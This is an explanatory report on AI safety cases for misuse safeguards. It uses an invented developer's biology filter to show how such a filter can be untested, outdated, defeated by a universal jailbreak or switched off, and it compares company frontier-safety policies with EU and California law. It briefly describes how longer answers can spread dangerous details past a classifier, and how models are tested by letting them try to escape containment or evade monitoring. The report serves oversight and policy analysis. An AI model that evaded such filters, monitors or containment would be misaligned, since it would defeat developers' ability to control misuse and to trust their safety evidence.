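# How AI safety cases treat safeguards that are untested or out of date

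## What a safety case is and how a safeguard can be untested or out of date

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written them for reactors, railways and military aircraft for decades, and since 2024 the idea has spread to the most capable AI models. Developers of those models increasingly accept that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and they justify releasing it by pointing to safeguards, which are measures meant to lower the risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions. That justification depends on evidence that the safeguards work. Some safeguards have no such evidence, and for others the evidence concerns an earlier model, attacks that have since improved, or a filter that was mistakenly left off.

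### Origins in nuclear power and defence

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the fire at Windscale eight years earlier. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as part of a wider move away from prescriptive rules, in which the regulator would set goals and operators, who knew their plants best, would choose how to meet them. Other industries followed, usually after a disaster. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. AI papers often borrow their definition from the British military's Defence Standard 00-56, which asks for an argument that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Each safety case therefore covers one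 system in one setting. If either changes, the developer needs a new argument, or at least a reason why the old one still applies.

The standard example of a flawed safety case also comes from defence. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, with 14 service personnel aboard, a year or so after outside contractors had worked on its safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the independent review, recalled that their work produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, reprints his list of common failings in *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors. Some cases described an old aircraft as designed and ignored decades of wear. Others went unused, and the full Nimrod case was accessible from only one computer terminal.

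Under the same guide, operators should state any time limit on a case's validity and review each case at least every ten years, unless they can justify a longer gap. The guide also lists symptoms of a bad case, including a description that does not match the real plant and key safety measures that nobody has put in place. ONR rewrote the guide partly to make safety cases working documents again, according to *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). So the industry with the longest experience of the method still struggles to keep its cases in use. There is also no robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer; Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them largely on face validity.

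### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the method to AI policy, divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective states what "safe enough" means. One example in the paper limits acceptable risk to a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Arguments break the objective into smaller claims which, if all true, imply that the developer has met it. Evidence supports those claims with material such as test results, expert judgement and records of procedure. A reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

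A safety case's scope sets the conditions under which its argument holds. It covers the model, its safeguards and who can use it, and should also list the changes that would call for an updated case. Buhl and colleagues allow the scope to include a time limit, such as two years, and stated assumptions, such as a safeguard's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). In their scheme, a new jailbreak can trigger a revision. An outdated safeguard may therefore have good evidence that no longer falls within the scope, whereas an untested one leaves a gap in the evidence.

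In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that work on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of release, whereas a traditional case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of decisions made throughout their development, and that a test before delivery is only one step. Their criticism of the emphasis is fair, although Buhl and colleagues do describe a "living document" with regular updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the obstacles to making those updates: too much operational data to check, no common standards for managing changing evidence, and few tools for revising an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes.

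### Unable, or able but safeguarded

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts AI safety arguments into four types, which it illustrates with reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant. Two other types appeal to the robber's honesty and to the word of a trusted expert. A control argument, such as that the robber is in jail, rests on restrictions that someone has imposed. For misuse of an AI model, these restrictions are the developer's safeguards.

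A developer supports an inability argument with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. If the model cannot give useful help even when it answers every question, the argument does not depend on whether a filter works. Once the model can give such help, the developer can no longer use the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise says that a model with dangerous capabilities needs explicit measures against misuse, and that the safety case has to show that they work.

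Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each began to say that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, which meant that their safety arguments for biology had to rely on safeguards. The watchdog site AI Lab Watch recorded this change in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. The same model can need a safeguards argument for one danger and an inability argument for another. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the company relies on safeguards for that danger. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind, which is an inability argument. Inability arguments can quickly stop being valid. In 2026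 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its own policy, after rating earlier models one level lower.

### Kinds of safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes three kinds of safeguard against misuse. System safeguards stop a person who already has access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep dangerous people away from the system. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time.

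A worked example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, shows what these look like in practice:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- Classifiers, which are smaller models, check each question and each answer and block those they judge harmful.
- Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account.
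- Account bans remove people who keep making suspicious requests.
- Bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks.
- Rapid patching retrains the model and its classifiers on jailbreaks as they come to light.

Neither document covers another kind of safeguard, security against theft of the model, but all the safeguards they describe depend on it, because someone who steals the model can remove its filters.

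*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a deployed classifier that detects restricted biology questions, which the system then passes to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85%. It reports checking that the new version still generally caught harmful questions and professional research that could be used for good or harm. This check was necessary because tests of the old classifier could not show whether the new one worked.

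### One filter in five states

Tarn is an invented developer whose assistant could give a novice real help towards making a pathogen. Tarn uses a classifier to block questions seeking such help before they reach the assistant, and its safety case borrows the numbered claims of Clymer and colleagues. Their method begins with red-teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguards and the developer records how long they need to get harmful requests answered. A mathematical model then converts those times into an estimate of risk. The relevant claims are paraphrased below in plainer words.

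| Claim | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise the risk above a set threshold |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month |
| C2.2 | Tests give a cautious upper limit on the risk one month ahead |
| C2.2.1 | The main test does not overstate how well the safeguards work |
| C2.2.1.3 | The safeguards in the test are a cautious stand-in for those in use |
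| C2.2.1.4 | The red team has at least the skill and resources of a novice attacker |
| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves in the test as it does in use |
| C2.3 | The current estimate, projected one month ahead, is below the threshold |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place and keep working |

Tarn is in a hurry and releases the assistant without testing the filter, so nobody knows how well it works. C2.2.1 fails first, because it describes the quality of a test that never took place. C2.3 then has no estimate to compare with the threshold. Tarn might rely on its own engineers' opinion instead, but ONR's guide lists expert judgement without enough rigour and challenge as a symptom of a poor case.

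Suppose Tarn did test the filter thoroughly, but on last year's model. The new model gives longer answers and spreads dangerous details across them, so no single passage triggers the classifier. C2.2.1.5 fails because the test used a different model. A change of configuration can cause a similar failure. If the red team attacked the public chat page, but business customers reach the same model through a connection with a looser filter, C2.2.1.3 fails. For this reason, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major configuration instead of once per model.

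A mismatch between testing and real use can be acceptable if the developer can explain why it is harmless. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, patching runs after every three successful harmful requests during the test but only once a day in real use, so the tested defences seem stronger than the deployed ones. Experts in the example accept this because a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. Developers also need a reason to think that earlier results still apply, or new results, whenever they reuse a safeguard, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards of Fable 5.

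Both versions of Tarn's filter so far are unverified safeguards, meaning that nobody has shown that they are effective for this model and this use. A lapsed safeguard once had good evidence, but that evidence no longer holds.

A safeguard can become out of date through age alone. Suppose Tarn tested the right filter on the right model eleven months ago, has changed nothing since, and no one has reported a break. The forecast in C2.2 reaches only one month ahead, and that month ended long ago, so the "current" estimate in C2.3 is no longer current. C2.2.1.4 is also weaker, because the red team did not have the jailbreaks that have appeared since the test. Clymer and colleagues would have the red team keep working throughout the deployment, for instance through a standing bounty. In nuclear practice, a full review can wait ten years. The difference makes some sense, because steel ages at a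 rate that engineers can measure and plan for, whereas a filter can lose its value the day someone posts a new jailbreak.

Someone then publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The filter is still in place, but it has not kept working, so the second half of C3 is now false. Tarn's case may still hold for a while, because it now relies on C2.1, the promise to correct the problem within a month. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards using illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice needs time to turn answers into a weapon. But they chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, and they warn that it would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause mass harm in a few days. If Tarn has no fix after a month and leaves access open, C2.1 fails too.

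In the last version of the story, the filter is sound, the test is recent and no jailbreak defeats it, but an engineer has left it off for one group of customers. The first half of C3 fails. C2.2.1.3 also fails, because the test was meant to represent the deployed filter and these customers have none. More red-teaming would not reveal the fault unless the testers used that group's connection, so Tarn needs an inventory of where the filter is running. AI Lab Watch raised this doubt about real companies in 2025, when it found that some safeguards seemed adequate if enabled but could not tell whether they were always enabled. The example case supports C3 only with the developer's own procedural commitments and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards, and neither rules out a mistake by the developer's staff.

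A safeguard's credit is the reduction in risk that a developer claims for it, and the residual risk is the risk left over. Full credit for Tarn's filter would be hard to defend in any of the five versions. But the untested filter may stop nearly every attacker, the one last tested eleven months ago probably still stops many, and the one that is switched off stops none. Company policies and laws settle some of what a developer must do in these cases, but they leave open much of the main question, which is what a safety case should claim for a safeguard in each state.

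## What company policies and laws require of safeguards

Six documents contain the main public rules on safeguards for the most capable AI models, and companies wrote four of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk, and its version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) serves a similar purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

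The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. Developers that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026, and its heaviest duties apply to large developers.

Under all six documents, the developer is the first to judge whether its safeguards work well enough. The documents differ on what the developer must show and what happens if it cannot show it.

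| Document | What the developer must show | Who judges it | Regular review | What forces an earlier review | If the evidence fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Which safeguards are in place, how effective they are and what risk remains | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report every 3–6 months | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly higher risks | No automatic halt; delay in some competitive situations |
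| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | That safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | No fixed interval | A change that makes the old report inapplicable, or signs that a safeguard is not working | No release at the High threshold; no further development at Critical until a standard exists |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | That residual risk is acceptable, and when that might cease to be true | OpenAI, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Model report check every 6 months; framework every 12 | A material change in capability or use, or a serious incident | No release without further safeguards |
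| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | An adequate safety case for each critical capability level reached | An internal governance body | Framework yearly | New red-teaming results or threat models | No general release |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | That risks are acceptable and safeguards withstand attack | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Model report every 6 months, with exceptions; framework every 12 | A stated condition comes true, a material change, a serious incident, or doubt about earlier tests | The developer may not proceed, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model |
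| California's Act | How it assesses risk and applies safeguards, in published documents | The developer | Framework yearly | A new or substantially modified model needs a new report | No ban on release; fines for breaking the Act or the developer's own framework |

### What a developer must show before release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed procedure. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI then works out how a person could cause severe harm with the model and matches each route to one or more safeguards. For each safeguard, it chooses how to measure effectiveness and how effective the safeguard must be. It reports the results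 in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence.

Tarn, the invented developer with the biology filter, could not complete such a report for a filter it had never tested, because it would have no measurement to enter. But OpenAI chooses its own measurements and pass marks, so two companies could follow the same procedure and accept very different filters.

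The procedure is less clear about a filter that Tarn tested on last year's model. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release externally, and to significant changes in an existing deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, if they make the old report inapplicable. But OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, and thinks most deployments may need few new ones and little extra stress-testing. Reuse is sensible if the new model behaves like the old one in the ways that matter to the filter, but the passage on reuse gives no test for whether it does.

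OpenAI's governance framework covers smaller disasters than its older Preparedness Framework, which deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance framework includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Before release, OpenAI has to judge the residual risk acceptable with an appropriate safety margin, and its assessment has to include how well the safeguards work.

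Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, had a similar release test, which required systems open to the general public to pass intensive red-teaming. The current version does not make release conditional on such a test. Instead, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the protections against known chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in 2025. For example, its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose.

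That commitment gives outsiders a fixed minimum and rules out replacing a good filter with a worse one. It does less to stop safeguards going out of date. If attackers have found better jailbreaks since 2025, a filter only as robust as the first classifiers will stop fewer attacks. To address this, Anthropic keeps assessing the threat from jailbreaks through red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, though it says it cannot make guarantees about attackers who continually adapt.

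In the same policy, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. Under this standard, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. This would probably require a strong case that a jailbreaker could not "reliably, sustainably circumvent" the safeguards. A filter that held for a week and then failed would not be enough. Anthropic expects to meet the standard continuously but does not commit to doing so regardless of what its competitors do.

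Anthropic presents its evidence in Risk Reports, which list the safeguards in place for the models they cover, discuss how effective those safeguards are and assess the remaining risk. It publishes the reports on a schedule and can release a new model without waiting for the next one. It must publish a separate analysis with any new model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, but not with a minor upgrade.

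Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the general release of models that have reached a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold. Staff develop safeguards, test their robustness and write up the assessment as a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate.

The EU Code requires safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. When a developer's argument depends on a particular safeguard, the developer has to test that safeguard especially rigorously. Developers also have to consider whether the safeguard works as planned, how far people can get round it or switch it off, and how likely its effectiveness is to change over time. A developer that reports only a filter's score on the day of the test has not addressed this last requirement.

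California's Act does not specify how effective safeguards must be. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it applies safeguards, how it reviews their adequacy when deciding whether to release a model, and how it uses outside parties to assess them. It must follow that framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Tarn could not call an untested filter proven. But if Tarn's framework allowed the release and Tarn described the filter honestly, the Act would not prohibit the release.

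### Who judges the evidence

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders from different departments, reads the Safeguards Report. It can recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI also has the group consider what other companies have released and how well they safeguard it. The company's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a safety committee of the board.

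The second option matters most when there is little evidence about a safeguard, because it allows the group to treat missing evidence as a reason for more testing without declaring the safeguard inadequate. Under the framework, the group should keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. That could favour a quick test of the one weak point over repeating the whole exercise.

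Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. They then share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that rival models already pose.

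An outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not properly assess its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. A report on biology filters could therefore be published without an outside review, although Anthropic says it is working towards making external review a normal practice. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its procedures, but not whether the safeguards work.

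OpenAI commits to having third parties stress-test its safeguards if it decides that a deployment warrants this and good testing is available. The EU Code normally requires independent evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. Under the Code, the developer also sends its model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can question the report, but the developer does not need its approval before release. In California, no agency approves a framework or a release, and the attorney general can act only after a breach.

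### Review dates and early triggers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as they were on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If a safeguard later departs from that description in a noteworthy way, even temporarily, Anthropic must disclose the change and its effect on the risk, generally in the next report.

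Suppose Tarn had adopted this policy and an engineer switched off its filter for one group of customers the day after a report's coverage date. If Tarn published that report a month later and the next one six months after that, the public might not learn of the lapse for about seven months, though Tarn's own staff might find and fix it within hours. The policy also directs the company to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes to its safeguards do not significantly increase the risk.

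Two events oblige Anthropic to publish an analysis between reports: the public release of a significantly more capable model, and a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither involves a safeguard, so a new universal jailbreak would not by itself require such an analysis, even if it led Anthropic to retrain its classifiers the same day.

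OpenAI's governance framework has a schedule and a list of triggers. The company will update the model report for a model covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially raise the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk has changed.

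OpenAI will in any case decide every six months whether an update is necessary for its most capable models. It will consider one unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

Under the first exception, Tarn could skip the six-monthly update because the model its filter protects has not changed, even though the filter is eleven months old and attackers have had that time to improve. Tarn would have to act only if it had reason to think that the old justification had been undermined, and it might not discover such a reason without a new test.

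The EU Code requires a new report for a developer's most capable models every six months unless an exception applies. Its list of events that trigger an update is longer than OpenAI's. A developer must also update its report when new developments cast serious doubt on its earlier tests or when testing methods improve substantially. A published jailbreak that the original red team did not have could qualify. If the developer plans a change that would undermine the report, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

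Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will check any reasonable evidence it finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, and review whether they are still sufficient. The framework sets no fixed date for reviewing a safeguard. Google DeepMind revises a safety case after release as red-teaming and its understanding of the threats develop, and it reviews its own framework at least once a year.

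California law requires a yearly review of the developer's framework. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents that the law defines as critical involve actual harm or a model escaping control, so a jailbreak that nobody had used to hurt anyone would not usually count.

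### Stating in advance when a justification would fail

OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". OpenAI draws these conditions from the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group and, where available and appropriate, from outside experts.

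Measure 7.2 of the EU Code's safety and security chapter requires a model report to contain a detailed justification for accepting the risk and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 gives the occurrence of such a condition as an example of a reason to update the report. OpenAI's framework also requires these conditions to be recorded and has a general requirement to update a report that has been undermined, but its examples of what triggers an update do not include the recorded conditions. OpenAI has signed the Code, so Measure 7.6 applies to it anyway.

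If Tarn signed the Code, it might write that its argument holds unless one of these things happens:

- Someone publishes a universal jailbreak and Tarn cannot fix it within a month.
- A new version of the assistant gives answers that the filter was not trained to read.
- Business customers gain access through a connection without the filter.

Each condition corresponds to a claim in the safety case that could become false. Writing the conditions down before release makes it harder for Tarn to dismiss a failure as unimportant later, when customers already depend on the product. It also gives the staff who monitor the filter a list of things to watch for.

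Under this method, a developer can list only the failures it foresees, although the general duty to update a materially undermined report covers some of the rest. The Code also does not require the conditions to be measurable, so Tarn could write "if jailbreaks become significantly more effective" and argue later about what "significantly" meant. The developer sends the full report to the AI Office but need not publish all of it, so outside researchers who discover a jailbreak may not know that it meets one of the conditions.

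None of the six documents sets an expiry date for individual safeguards. Their deadlines apply to whole reports or frameworks, and a company can renew a report without retesting everything in it. Tarn could publish a new risk report every three months, describe the same filter each time and cite the same red-teaming exercise from last year. A careful reader would notice the date of the test, and Tarn would have to discuss honestly how effective the filter still was, but it would not automatically have to stop relying on the result.

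A developer could use the Code's list of conditions to set its own expiry date, though the Code does not require this. Tarn might state that its justification fails if no skilled red team has attacked the filter in the past three months. If three months passed without such a test, Tarn would have grounds to update its report. This would be similar to the proposal by Buhl and colleagues that a safety case can include a time limit in its scope.

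### What follows if the evidence fails

OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, and the April 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified a standard for them. This requirement became urgent when OpenAI said it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its main safety document, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical.

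OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would then have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Lowering the requirements could make an insufficient safeguard sufficient without any new evidence that it works.

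The Preparedness Framework is less definite about what happens after release. OpenAI promises to review safeguards that seem not to be working, but it sets no deadline and no rule about whether the model stays available in the meantime. The EU Code is more direct. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it requires the developer to take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The developer may proceed again only after a new assessment finds the risk acceptable.

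Anthropic's policy has changed most on whether to halt when safeguards are inadequate. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Conditions for halting were common in early company policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found them in all three policies it examined for an early comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

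Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations involving what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Outside those situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to improve its safeguards.

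Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

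The argument has some force for risks that depend on the whole industry. It is weaker for a failed biology filter on Anthropic's own model, where fixing the filter or restricting access would reduce the danger unless other companies' models already offered the same help. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Flexibility lets Anthropic respond sensibly to a safeguard that has partly failed, but it also means outsiders cannot predict from the policy what Anthropic will do.

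In California, a developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own published framework, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement that the Act forbids. A failed safeguard has no automatic consequence. The Act therefore gives developers some reason to promise less, because a company that had promised to withdraw a model after a serious jailbreak would run a legal risk if it kept the model available, while one that had promised only to review the problem would not.

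### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases during training

All six documents focus on models that a company releases or uses, although some also cover development. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for an earlier stage, training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment.

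The documentation must cover three kinds of safeguard. Alignment training should make the model less likely to misbehave, containment should keep it inside a closed computing environment, and monitoring should catch any misbehaviour that still occurs. The main danger at this stage is the model's own conduct, whereas Tarn's filter guards against a malicious user. But evidence for these safeguards can become outdated just as evidence for the filter can, because the model keeps changing throughout training.

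Once a team has written its safety case, another team member writes a dissent. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, this person looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. Requiring a written dissent gives one person the job of finding them. At Tarn, a colleague with that job might have asked which model the filter was tested on.

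The case then goes to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. This is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, which lets leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case, and *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that this should count in their performance reviews. A research head might therefore be both responsible for a run and one of its reviewers, which makes the other two vetoes more important.

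If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately activate a plan to pause all related training runs. As 卜 describes it, the possibility that the case is invalid is enough to trigger the plan. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI instead checks the evidence that a safeguard is failing first, then reviews whether its protections are sufficient. The difference is reasonable if a training run is easier to stop than a product that customers depend on. A separate rule would automatically pause a run if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time.

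In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines, saying they would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried them out. He wanted more people to have a veto, ideally including the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power was not confined to one level of management. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it. That would help with re-validation, since a blocked attempt shows what a safeguard has to stop before the safeguard fails. He thought even the full list would not make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

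In September OpenAI described the guidelines as a work in progress. 卜 and IT之家 reported that the company was already applying the recommendations and expected to revise them. By 18 November OpenAI described at least part of the programme as established practice. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and had paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

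The November post also describes continual testing of one safeguard, the closed environment. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to escape it, reach the live internet or contact other models they should be isolated from. OpenAI uses these attempts to check whether the containment still holds against its current models, so the evidence does not depend on a single test before training began.

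## The case for counting only tested safeguards

On the strictest view, a safety case should claim for a safeguard only what tests have shown. Tarn's filter is untested, so Tarn has to estimate the risk as if the filter were absent, though it may still switch the filter on and probably should. If that estimate is too high, Tarn cannot release the assistant until skilled people have tried to break the filter and Tarn has recorded how long it took them.

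Buhl and colleagues say a reviewer should assume that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. If a filter is untested, the reviewer has only the developer's intentions to go on. Engineers do rely on some parts without testing them in place, because they can calculate how much load a beam will carry from the properties of steel. No comparable theory predicts how a classifier will respond to a prompt that nobody has written yet, and attackers will search for prompts it handles badly.

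Giving credit without a test would also reward developers for not testing. Suppose Tarn's engineers guess that the filter stops 90% of harmful requests, and reviewers accept the guess. A proper test would take weeks. It might raise the figure to 95%, which would help Tarn little, or lower it to 60%, which could block the release, so Tarn is better off not testing. If the filter gets no credit until it is tested, any result above zero helps Tarn, so the company has a reason to test early, while it can still fix any flaws the red team finds.

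A strict reviewer doesn't have to demand a full retest whenever something changes, if the developer can explain why the change is harmless. But Tarn has to give that explanation for a filter last tested on an older model, and without it the old result doesn't count.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a rule of this kind for the whole industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that progress past each of a series of capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The company favours marking the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, developers would have to meet criteria for how reliably they can monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on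 superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. He wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold.

OpenAI chose monitoring because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that trend continues, evidence about monitoring will go out of date with each generation of models, since a monitor that caught one model's misbehaviour may miss the next model's. A rule that requires new proof at each threshold therefore suits monitoring.

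The proposal would also apply earlier than most existing rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that company safety frameworks had mainly dealt with deploying finished models, as Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reported. Under the proposal, a developer without adequate safeguards would have to stop advancing even if it planned no release.

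OpenAI wants the thresholds to be common to all developers because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a disadvantage. It says that it lost real ground to competitors when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work. If every leading developer kept to a shared threshold, OpenAI would also have little reason to use the exception in its Preparedness Framework that applies when rivals are less careful.

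The post leaves out most of what a developer would need to apply the rule. It doesn't give a perplexity value for the first threshold, specify a test of monitoring or name a body to judge the result. OpenAI acknowledges that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. Developers would also have to measure perplexity on the same text for their figures to be comparable. "Demonstrating" could mean months of attack by outsiders or a memo from the company's own staff. OpenAI has accepted the strict view's burden of proof but has not yet said what evidence would meet it.

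### How an example case turns red-teaming into a decision

Clymer and colleagues describe what would meet this requirement, at least for one danger. Their paper follows a fictional developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer releases the assistant only if it estimates that the added risk is below a threshold.

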